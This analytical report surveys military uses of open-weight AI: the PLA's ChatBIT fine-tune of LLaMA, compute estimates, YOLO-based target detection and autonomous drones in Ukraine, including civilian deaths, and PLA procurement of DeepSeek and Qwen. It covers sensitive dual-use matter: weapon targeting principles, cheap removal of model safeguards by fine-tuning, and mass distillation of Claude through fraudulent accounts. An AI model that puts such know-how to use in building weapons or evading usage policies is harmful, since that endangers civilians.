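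Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any PLA use of the company's models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The policy banned military use, but Meta had few ways to enforce it. On its face, the ban also covered the US Army, whose researchers had already fine-tuned Llama 2. RSIS reports that Meta changed the policy in November 2024 to let US agencies and defence contractors use Llama for cybersecurity and intelligence.

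Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens in most training sets, and questioned what the researchers had achieved. The comparison is a little unfair, because LLaMA was already pretrained, and a small set of examples can noticeably change how a pretrained model answers. Pineau's doubt is more convincing if the researchers wanted to teach the model many new facts.

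### How much computing it takes

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a rule for estimating the computing needed to train a language model. Each token takes about six operations per parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. So the total is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Touvron and colleagues trained LLaMA-13B on one trillion tokens. The length of ChatBIT's dialogues is unknown, so suppose they averaged 500 tokens each and the researchers fine-tuned all the weights in a single pass.

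| | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 13 billion | 50 million (100,000 × 500) | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ |

On these assumptions, pretraining took about 20,000 times as much computing as fine-tuning. This ratio depends only on the number of tokens, because the number of parameters cancels out. If the dialogues averaged 2,000 tokens and the researchers made three passes over them, the ratio would fall to about 1,700. Low-rank adaptation would raise it, because it does not calculate changes to the fixed weights and so needs only about 67 per cent of the computing of full fine-tuning, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing Thinking Machines Lab's results.

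Pretraining LLaMA-13B took 135,168 chip-hours on A100s. At the same efficiency, one twenty-thousandth of that compute would take one chip just under seven hours. Full fine-tuning of a model this size would need more memory than one A100 has, but low-rank adaptation would fit.

The US Army's third model provides a rough check on the calculation. Its training run took 104 chip-hours on A100s, about one eight-hundredth of the 82,432 Meta used to pretrain its 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. That is a larger share than ChatBIT's because the Army researchers made three passes through 800,000 examples, in total 24 times as many as in one pass through ChatBIT's dataset. Neither figure includes failed runs, staff or the work of collecting examples.

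### An early warning about cheap fine-tuning

An early paper on the danger, *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall et al., 2023), argued that cheaper fine-tuning would let more people add abilities to public models without paying for pretraining, and that overseers would struggle to test all the altered versions. Its main example was a small group planning a chemical attack. Cheaper fine-tuning lowers the group's costs but does little for the governments trying to stop it, whose main difficulties are detecting attackers and reaching them across borders.

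They also considered the objection that pretraining will become cheap, so nobody will need to download a model. They calculated that if GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and the cost halved every nine months, it would still take about 12 years to fall to $1,000.

Later work supports Chan and colleagues on cost. They wrote that low-rank adaptation, which costs less than full fine-tuning, appeared to match its results, and Thinking Machines Lab has since shown that it does for most datasets of the usual size. They also noted that researchers disagreed about whether examples written by other models were useful for fine-tuning. The US Army's third model suggests that they can be, but Ruiz and Sell changed the base model at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the examples contributed. The low cost probably matters most to small groups like the one in Chan and colleagues' example, since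 large states could have paid far more.

Removing safeguards already looked cheap, but Chan and colleagues were less sure that a malicious group could find the right data, and they saw "substantial uncertainty" about whether it could add abilities that a model lacked. Later evidence suggests that they were right to be cautious.

### What fine-tuning does not supply

ChatBIT and TRACLM both learned from public material. Such material can teach a model military vocabulary and doctrine, but not where an enemy's units are today. An army that has a model's weights can train it on secrets without sending them to a company, which Ruiz and Sell count as an advantage over commercial services. However, Haver describes a November 2023 article in which researchers at the Academy of Military Science complained that they had too little text on defence technology and that state secrets were hard to use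 for training. One likely reason is that a model can repeat its training data to anyone who queries it, so every user might need clearance for all of it. Even so, a Chinese state-owned defence institute applied in December 2024 for a patent on training a military model with reports from human sources, intercepted signals and other intelligence.

Another language model can write the training examples, but only if someone already has the documents. For target recognition, someone also has to collect images and label the objects in them.

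Armies also need reliable tests. Ruiz and Sell judged their first two models by reading their answers to a standard set of prompts. They then built MilBench, a set of tests based on Army doctrine and assessments, to get an objective measure. A good score on doctrine doesn't show that a model can summarise a confused battlefield report correctly.

Researchers at AVIC, a Chinese state-owned aircraft manufacturer, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar while another AI system made quick tactical adjustments. According to Cheung, the combination improved scores in a simulation by about 25 to 31 per cent. Simulator scores make testing easier and this result clearer than ChatBIT's, but its reliability depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

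Fine-tuning can even make a model invent more facts, the problem ChatBIT's developers hoped to solve. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested this by varying the share of training examples that contained facts the model did not already know, then asking it questions without letting it consult documents. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than examples that fitted what it already knew, and its tendency to invent answers rose in proportion to how many new facts it had learned.

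*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that names learned in fine-tuning become more likely answers in unrelated contexts. An intelligence model trained on hundreds of new unit names might therefore name those units in answers to unrelated questions. The risk is lower when the examples only teach a format or draw on facts the model already has. For new information, it is usually safer to have the model search a database of current reports and answer from what it finds. Building such a system is part of applying the model rather than fine-tuning it.

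The base model also limits what fine-tuning can achieve. Touvron and colleagues briefly fine-tuned their largest LLaMA model, which has 65 billion parameters, to follow instructions. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, rose from 63.4 to 68.9 per cent. Before any fine-tuning, LLaMA-13B, the base for ChatBIT, scored only 46.9 per cent, 16.5 points below the larger model. That gap is three times the larger model's gain from fine-tuning.

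More intensive training, such as Z.ai's work on GLM-5.3, can produce better results but is likely to cost far more. An army with a weak base model would probably gain more by switching to a newer open-weight release than by collecting another 100,000 dialogues. The PLA seems to have made such a switch. Haver judges that it very likely adopted DeepSeek's models soon after they became prominent in early 2025.

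## Building open models and code into drones

Drone developers in the Russia-Ukraine war have used free software to detect objects in images and to fly small aircraft. They also had to collect battlefield images, fit their models onto cheap chips, cope with jamming and decoys, and keep retraining the models as the enemy adapted. In mid-2025 neither side was using AI-guided drones in large numbers. A year later, automatic lock-on had become common, and Russia was attacking the city of Zaporizhzhia with experimental drones that, according to Ukrainian investigators, picked their own targets.

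### From an image to boxes and labels

To recognise targets, a drone needs an object detector, a neural network that draws boxes around the things in an image and labels them. One well-known family of detectors is YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once". Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) described the first version in *You Only Look Once* and released its code and several trained models. Joseph Redmon later gave up computer vision research over its military uses, but *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still counts YOLO among the most widely used detectors for robots, self-driving cars and video surveillance.

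The first YOLO resizes an image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into 49 square cells, seven across and seven down. The cell that contains the centre of an object is responsible for detecting it. Each cell proposes two boxes, 98 in all, and gives each one a position, a width, a height and a confidence score. Redmon and colleagues trained the network to make this score equal to

confidence = Pr(object) × IOU

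Pr(object) is the probability that the box contains an object. IOU, or intersection over union, measures how well the predicted box matches the correct one. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and it ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect fit.

For each cell, the program also estimates the probability of each kind of object, assuming the cell contains one. It multiplies that probability by the box's confidence. If a box has a confidence of 0.6 and the probability of "truck" in its cell is 0.8, the box scores 0.48 as a truck. The program then discards low-scoring boxes and, where several boxes cover the same object, keeps the highest-scoring one.

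YOLO does all this in a single pass through the network. An older detector, R-CNN, examined about 2,000 candidate regions per image and needed more than 40 seconds. YOLO handled 45 images a second on a desktop graphics card, fast enough for live video. A smaller version, with nine main layers instead of 24, handled 155 images a second but scored 52.7 per cent on a standard accuracy test, compared with 63.4 per cent for the full version. According to *YOLO* (Pu, 2026), the second version, published a year later, reached 78.6 per cent at 40 images a second.

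The first YOLO was weak on small objects, and most targets look small from the air. If the detector places a box five pixels too far to one side, the IOU is still about 0.90 for a box 100 pixels wide, but only 0.33 for a box 10 pixels wide. Targets also look smaller with distance. If the camera's view is two kilometres wide, a vehicle seven metres long covers fewer than two of the 448 pixels across the image. The range at which a drone can recognise a vehicle therefore depends on its lens and image resolution as well as its model.

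### Recognition, tracking and navigation

An object detector recognizes what is in a single image. A tracker follows one object from one image to the next, and it does not have to recognize the object because a pilot can point it out.

Kateryna Bondar describes several trackers in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. One company, The Fourth Law, makes a module that costs about $50 to $100 and contains a camera and a small computer. It fits common first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer using live video from the drone. In a demonstration, the pilot found a moving truck and flipped a switch. One algorithm then followed the truck while another flew the drone towards it.

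Because satellite signals are easy to jam, some drones navigate by comparing images from their cameras with stored pictures of the terrain. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), a study by AIN with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, says American Tomahawk cruise missiles did this in the 1980s. The method has since become much cheaper. AIN reports that a computer the size of a credit card is now enough, though drones that detect and classify targets need a more powerful one.

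CSIS uses "autonomous navigation" broadly, to include "last-mile navigation", in which software takes over the final approach once the pilot has confirmed the target. A drone can do that with a tracker and good flight control, even without a detector. The US Defense Department calls a weapon autonomous only if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. By that definition, a drone that flies itself into a truck its pilot has chosen is not an autonomous weapon.

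### What open software leaves out

CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers save time and money by starting with existing vision models and open frameworks, which supply network designs and training code. The Ukrainian company ZIR System uses ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot whose developers have pledged not to help weaponise it. ArduPilot plans routes and sends back flight data, so ZIR did not have to program those functions itself.

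Developers train general-purpose detectors mostly on everyday photographs. Redmon and colleagues used a dataset with 20 types of object, including dogs, buses and sofas. Such a detector can't label a howitzer unless someone trains it on pictures of howitzers.

Those pictures take a lot of effort, as the work of Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry, shows. The team began in 2022 as a group of volunteers who labelled footage from roadside cameras to track Russian vehicles. When Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine, the roadside footage became less useful, and so did the models trained on it. The team had to switch to drone footage, which had different angles, resolutions and object sizes. Volunteers and companies helped label it, and Avengers wrote common rules so that their labels would match.

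Avengers also built a separate set of images for testing. For a given Russian tank, this might include pictures of it in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes or behind an anti-drone net. A model that has only learned to recognise tanks in the open would do badly on these images, so testing can reveal the problem before the model is put on a drone.

Ukraine's government can exercise real control by restricting access to this data. Vetted companies can train models on selected parts of the ministry's collection, but only inside a protected system that keeps sensitive footage from leaving. This control is incomplete because companies can also gather images from social media or their own battlefield operations. ZIR, for example, trained its software on public data, and CSIS reports that the software can identify infantry, tanks, artillery and civilian cars.

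Drone developers also have to make their models small, because a drone has to process 30 or more images a second on a cheap chip that will probably be destroyed with it. Avengers found that small models, each for a particular type of footage, were much more accurate than one large model for all footage. Small models are also quicker to retrain. Developers of language models, by contrast, have mostly gained by making them bigger.

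Fitting the software to a drone takes time. ZIR's module is about the size of a bar of soap, but engineers need several weeks to a month to adjust it by hand for each new type of drone. Even experienced manufacturers can misjudge conditions at the front. The American company Skydio began developing automatic tracking in 2014 to film athletes, and later adapted it for military use. Its X2 drone did badly in Ukraine because Russian forces could easily jam its fixed radio frequencies, a problem that better object recognition would not have solved. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement.

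Both armies also use decoys, such as inflatable tanks and fake artillery. CSIS reports that AI can spot decoys that fool the human eye, but also that decoys can confuse recognition software. Both can be true, because a model may recognize the decoys in its training images but be fooled by newer ones. Engineers therefore keep retraining their models on new footage.

Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, detects incoming drones and missiles by their sound. According to CSIS, its team needs about a week to record enough of a new type of drone to train the model, and then updates every station remotely. Retraining a drone's vision model might take longer, because a vehicle looks different from every angle and in every season, but CSIS gives no typical time for this.

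Ukrainian developers start with open software but keep the finished product secret. According to CSIS, an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, so developers encrypt the software to slow down anyone who captures a drone. They seem to regard their own additions as the part worth protecting.

### Drones per hit

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. If each drone has the same chance *p* of hitting, independently of the others, the average number needed for one hit is 1/*p*, which is about 6.7 drones at 15 per cent and about 1.3 at 75 per cent.

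| Drone and pilot | Success rate in CSIS | Average drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV drone, most missions | 10 to 15% | 6.7 to 10 |
| Ordinary FPV drone, highly skilled pilot | 30 to 50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| Drone with autonomous navigation | 70 to 80% | 1.3 to 1.4 |

CSIS says that one or two drones are needed per target instead of eight or nine. One or two fits the calculation well, but eight or nine implies a success rate of 11 to 12.5 per cent, near the bottom of the range. The difference may come from averaging over easy and hard targets. If half the targets had a 10 per cent success rate and half had 20 per cent, the average rate would be 15 per cent, but hitting each target once would take an average of 7.5 drones instead of 6.7.

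CSIS also describes the improvement as three to four times, which is too low for most of the range it gives. An increase from 15 to 75 per cent is fivefold. A highly skilled pilot already hits 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so the improvement is only about one and a half to two and a half times. Autonomous navigation therefore helps novices most, and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

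These numbers are estimates, not results from a trial or a count of flights. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on them, which makes them somewhat more credible, but the manufacturers had products to sell. Crews may also have used the better drones on easier targets. A hit doesn't always destroy the target, because the software can usually steer a drone into a tank but not into the tank's weakest point.

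Ukraine's purchasing figures are another reason for caution. If a $100 module raised a drone's success rate from 15 to 75 per cent, it would pay for itself on any drone that cost more than $25. Yet Ukraine planned to buy only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The technology was new and procurement takes time, but an army short of soldiers would probably have bought more if every unit could expect a fivefold improvement.

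The improvement can't all be attributed to open code. Much of it comes from the drone no longer needing a radio link during the last part of its flight. Russian jammers that protect a single vehicle work within about 200 to 300 metres, and a drone that has locked on to its target from farther away can fly through that zone without its pilot. This also requires a suitable camera, an onboard computer, flight-control software and a pilot who gets the drone close enough. CSIS doesn't separate the effects of these factors.

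The range of recognition software grew from 300 metres to an average of about one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in good conditions. A better detector probably helped, along with better cameras.

### Reports from the front in 2025

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that follows the war daily, is much less optimistic than CSIS. It found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones on a large scale in early June 2025. It quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years and called it "raw". The manufacturer said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away, half the average range CSIS gives, and that the drones had trouble following moving targets. Guidance usually worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters often failed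 to get close enough to use it.

The two accounts partly describe different equipment. Many FPV drones carry cheap, low-resolution analogue cameras, and some developers replace these with digital ones when they add guidance. CSIS's one-kilometre average may apply mainly to the better-equipped drones. The manufacturer's account seems more representative of the ordinary drone of early 2025, and it fits the small number of AI-enhanced drones Ukraine had ordered.

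Russia had similar trouble with the Lancet-3, an attack drone that could supposedly lock onto targets by itself. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locks onto an armoured vehicle, turns away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris.

Both armies also use fibre-optic drones as a simpler answer to jamming. These drones unwind a thin cable as they fly, so the pilot keeps control without a radio signal. The Institute for the Study of War thinks Russian developers probably turned to them to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature. The drones need no AI, but each one still needs its own pilot.

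The institute also cites an expert at CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center, who said Ukraine's AI came from commercial and open-source technology, was reaching its "glass ceilings", and would need investment to progress further. Ukraine was also short of computing power and people with AI experience, which free software cannot replace.

### The V2U

Russia's V2U drone seemed to be an early exception to this pattern. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) summarises what Ukraine's military intelligence found when it took captured examples apart. The drone carried a Chinese Leetop minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia module for robots and computer vision. It had a single satellite-navigation receiver, and the investigators assumed it navigated mainly by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. Most of the parts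 were Chinese, and a few came from Japan, Ireland and the United States.

Ukrainian intelligence said the V2U's key feature was its ability to find and select targets by itself. But the drone also had a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, which let a pilot fly it by hand. Any particular attack could have been made in either mode, so the hardware doesn't show how often the software chose the target.

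Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* (June 2025) adds that nobody outside Russia knew what the software had learned to attack. Armoured vehicles and howitzers are fairly easy to recognise because little else looks like them. But both armies were moving many soldiers in civilian vehicles, and a drone could hardly tell a soldier's car from a farmer's unless it recorded people in uniform getting in.

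An incident in May 2025 shows why this is worrying. Serhii Flash, who reports on drones on Telegram, described seven V2Us circling over the village of Velykyi Burluk and then diving at cars and people in its market. The published evidence doesn't establish whether the software mistook them for military targets, the software had learned to attack cars, or somebody in Russia was steering.

Calibre Defence considers the V2U's resistance to jamming its main strength. Flash reported 30 to 50 flights a day over three parts of the front, and assumed that the Russians were using the flights to train the AI. If so, the V2U fits the Institute for the Study of War's description at the time, that both armies were testing drones with limited AI but had not yet deployed them in large numbers.

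### Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, 2026

By August 2026 machine vision was in large-scale use, but only for locking onto a target that a pilot had chosen, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The institute's 2025 finding is therefore out of date for lock-on, but it held up for target selection, which was still experimental. Drones had become even more important. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, put their share of battlefield strikes at 95 per cent. Most of those drones presumably still had a pilot who picked the target.

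The New York Times investigation concerned an attack on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Its operators had sent it to the station. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone then chose its final target itself, using software trained to recognise propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it did not reach the tanks because it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

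The evidence that these drones were autonomous is stronger than it was for the V2U. They had cameras but no antennas for a pilot's signals, and the group of about six emitted no radio signals. This rules out ordinary remote control, but the drones could still have been flying to fixed coordinates. Investigators found stronger evidence in the software. The Jetson Orin module was unencrypted, so they could see its stored terrain images and code listing the types of object the drone was supposed to attack. Most of this evidence came from Ukrainian officials and experts. Reporters photographed the modules in two similar drones, but Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

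The module costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but buyers can get it from resellers (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). In Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine is also testing AI systems that select their own targets. By August, nobody had reported any deaths from them.

On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv with drones that used autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Autonomous guidance can mean only navigating without satellites, so this attack is weaker evidence of target selection than the one in July. Kryzhanivska also cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. Luzghin thinks Russia is using the city as a test range, with residents' videos showing where the drones hit. This is an inference,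 but it would explain why Russia flew the drones by day, when they are less effective.

Poor accuracy may not stop armies from using such weapons. AIN argues that even if the software is wrong 25 per cent of the time, an army can make up for it by launching more drones. That is a reasonable military calculation if the army doesn't care what the errant drones hit. An army that did care would need better data and much more testing, so a government willing to insist on low error rates could slow deployment.

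Neither Hubina nor Meduza names the detection model on these drones, so it is unclear whether Russia started with an open one, as many Ukrainian developers did. Having an open model may not have mattered much, because a state that can build cruise missiles could train its own small detector. In 2015, Redmon and colleagues pretrained most of YOLO's layers in about a week.

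## Who uses open-weight models for military purposes

The armed forces of China and the United States have both experimented with open-weight models. The PLA has asked suppliers for them since at least October 2024, but public records show far more about these requests than about how it uses the models. Two committees of the US Congress investigated Chinese open-weight models in 2026 and did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Armed groups might benefit more than any state from models they can download for free, but there is little evidence of how they use them.

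### Having a model and being able to use it

Armed forces with access to the same technology often get very different results from it. Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, explains this with adoption-capacity theory, which holds that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on its financial cost and the organisational change it requires. The financial cost depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the technology also has commercial uses. Organisational change is hardest when it threatens what a force sees as its main job, or the status of its leading officers, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

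Horowitz's main example is the aircraft carrier. Britain's navy invented it in 1918 but was committed to battleships and used carriers mainly to launch spotter planes for them. The Japanese and American navies had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into mobile airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. Money isn't always the obstacle to adopting new methods. In the mid-19th century every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and concentrate its forces quickly.

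Publishing a model's weights removes much of the financial cost of acquiring it, but doesn't reduce how much an organisation has to change to use it. Horowitz expected something like this in 2018, writing that an algorithm takes a lot of hardware to train but, as software, spreads easily once it exists. How much an organisation has to change depends on the use. Project Maven, which analysed drone footage, was fairly easy for the US military to adopt because it didn't threaten any high-status job. Swarms of cheap drones that replaced piloted aircraft would be much harder to adopt. By this reasoning, armies will probably adopt open-weight models first for translation, paperwork and image analysis.

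The theory has a weakness that Horowitz partly acknowledges. It is hard to measure whether an organisation is open to change until it has tried to change, so an analyst can explain its success by a capacity inferred only from that success.

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, doubt that commercial technologies close military gaps quickly. They study general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and depend on improvements in other technologies. For example, factories saved little energy by replacing a steam engine with one electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which required better machine tools and a new way of distributing power.

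Ding and Dafoe expect such technologies to change armies slowly and in many places at once, partly by making arms factories more productive. Their "industrial dependency hypothesis" is that the advantage goes to armies that can draw on plenty of civilian engineers, companies and infrastructure. For example, Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and its forces could not take full advantage of electrification.

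The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Horowitz treats rapid spread as only one of two possibilities. The other is that the most important military uses of AI come from military research and are hard to copy. The two views are also easier to reconcile for open-weight models, because anyone can copy the file in a day, while the skills needed to use it may take years to spread. In later work, Ding judged the United States better placed than China to spread AI skills through its economy, but conceded that such forecasts are speculative.

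Armies may adopt AI faster than they adopted electricity, though. For electric light they had to install generators and cables, whereas most already have computers. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and by March a PLA unit was asking for a system that worked with DeepSeek's models.

### Chinese papers and patents

Different kinds of document prove different things about the PLA's use of open-weight models. A research paper shows that somebody tried an idea, while a patent application shows only that somebody wants exclusive rights to one. A tender shows that a military unit wants to buy a product, and a contract shows that it has agreed to buy one. An analyst needs evidence of delivery and use to show that a system has been deployed.

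ChatBIT, the Llama-based intelligence chatbot, got as far as a paper. Many of the more striking claims about DeepSeek also come from papers and patents. In October 2025 The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Beihang University, a centre of military aviation research, is using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to attack other drones and light aircraft, according to its patent filing. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents it reviewed existed.

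Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and both times are odd. The system would have had 4.8 milliseconds per scenario, far too little for a large language model to write a useful sentence about it unless many copies ran at once. Human planners would have had about 17 seconds per scenario. More likely, ordinary simulation software ran the scenarios and DeepSeek helped to set them up or summarise the results.

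*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, describes similar claims from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and related institutes. According to one paper, DeepSeek's design takes about 40 per cent less energy to train than GPT-4-class systems. According to another, DeepSeek is about one-eighth the size of GPT-4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or energy use, so these comparisons are based on guesses.

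Drawing on work by PLA researchers, Cheung and Lau also describe DeepSeek's V3 as more compact than R1 and better suited to small drones. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and both have 671 billion parameters, so neither could fit on a small drone. Only the much smaller versions that DeepSeek made by distillation might fit on a vehicle.

### Distillation in military research

In July 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reproduces the review. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed more than 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more military-linked cases in the literature.

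The clearest military example is Unit 96941, a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers wanted help with sensitive software code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely on military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training examples for a model that sorts social media posts.

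Some of the other cases may have nothing to do with American models. The National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model for drones, and the Academy of Military Science used it to fit a target-recognition model onto tactical hardware in simulated operations at sea. Engineers commonly shrink models this way, often using their own larger model as the teacher. Reuters' count therefore shows how common distillation is in Chinese military research, but not how much that research relies on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

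A second Reuters review, of more than 300 mostly civilian documents, shows how distillation can be combined with an open-weight model. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's closed reasoning model o1, translated them and built 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B, which supplied almost everything except o1's answers. A military laboratory could use the same method.

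The PLA could also benefit indirectly from far larger efforts to collect model outputs. ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of collecting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts. If that is true and Alibaba used the exchanges to train Qwen, a PLA unit that installs a later Qwen model gets some of Claude's skills without contacting Anthropic.

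Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data. The PLA also worries about its own models being copied. In January 2026, researchers at its Army Engineering University proposed ways to stop an opponent from reconstructing a model from its public answers.

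### What the PLA asks suppliers for

Tenders are better evidence of military demand than papers are, because a tender comes with a budget and a deadline. Cheung and Lau found dozens of procurement documents over six months of 2025 with explicit requests for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The PLA's platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months. If "dozens" means about 50, DeepSeek appeared in one notice in 90,000. It may still be important, since an army presumably buys far more food and furniture than software, but it does not appear to dominate PLA purchasing.

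Reuters itself saw a dozen tenders that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, but it could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. It could not confirm Cheung's finding that the PLA was turning more to contractors who claim to use only Chinese hardware. Because Jamestown gave its work to Reuters in advance in both 2025 and 2026, the two organisations' findings are less independent than they may appear.

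The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has assembled its own collection of PLA procurement documents. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of AI-related PLA procurement documents from three years. The House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee include more procurement notices in their joint report of November 2026, which IANS summarises in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

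| Date | What the PLA asked for | Models named | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for an office network, adaptable to local use | Zhipu's GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions | DeepSeek and others | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
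| August 2025 | Translation, drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | Qwen, DeepSeek | IANS |
| May 2026 | Software and agent development on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | IANS |
| July 2026 | Medical records and help with clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen | IANS |
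| July 2026 | A cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions | DeepSeek | IANS |

Most of these requests fit Horowitz's theory, because translation, medical records and office software don't threaten any general's status. But the PLA's interest extends beyond clerical work. McFaul and Bresnick also found requests for a DeepSeek-enabled system to control groups of unmanned vehicles and for a DeepSeek model to use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

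The two cyber ranges have almost the same description. They may be separate purchases or one project that the PLA advertised more than once. If they are one project, counting notices overstates the number of projects. Because a range is a place to practise, its existence would show that the PLA wants to learn how to attack with AI, but not that it has done so.

McFaul and Bresnick write that their findings show the PLA "deploying" commercial models. But their examples are all requests, and they concede that procurement documents don't support comprehensive claims about adoption. The documents can also understate adoption, because the most sensitive projects probably never appear on a public platform, and a unit that downloads a free model onto computers it already owns has no reason to publish a tender.

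CSET's *Summary of “China’s Military AI Wish List”* covers thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which CSET sees as a sign that the PLA was experimenting. The short deadlines also suggest that the PLA expected suppliers to adapt existing technology, since few small companies could develop a capable model from scratch in that time.

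CSET adds that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. If Horowitz is right, this is a problem for the PLA, because officers who lack the skill to make good decisions may also be unable to recognize bad advice from a machine.

### Contracts and working systems

The best data on contracts come from CSET's study of 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The winners included 1,560 organisations, and 338 of them won at least two contracts. Close to three-quarters of those 338 were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than state-owned enterprises or research institutions did. Yet eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned companies or defence-affiliated research institutions.

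These results are consistent with each other. If each notice had a single winner, the 338 repeat winners shared 1,635 contracts, with the roughly 250 nontraditional vendors averaging about three each and the other 90 or so organisations about ten. The PLA's AI suppliers are therefore many small private companies and a smaller number of large state institutions.

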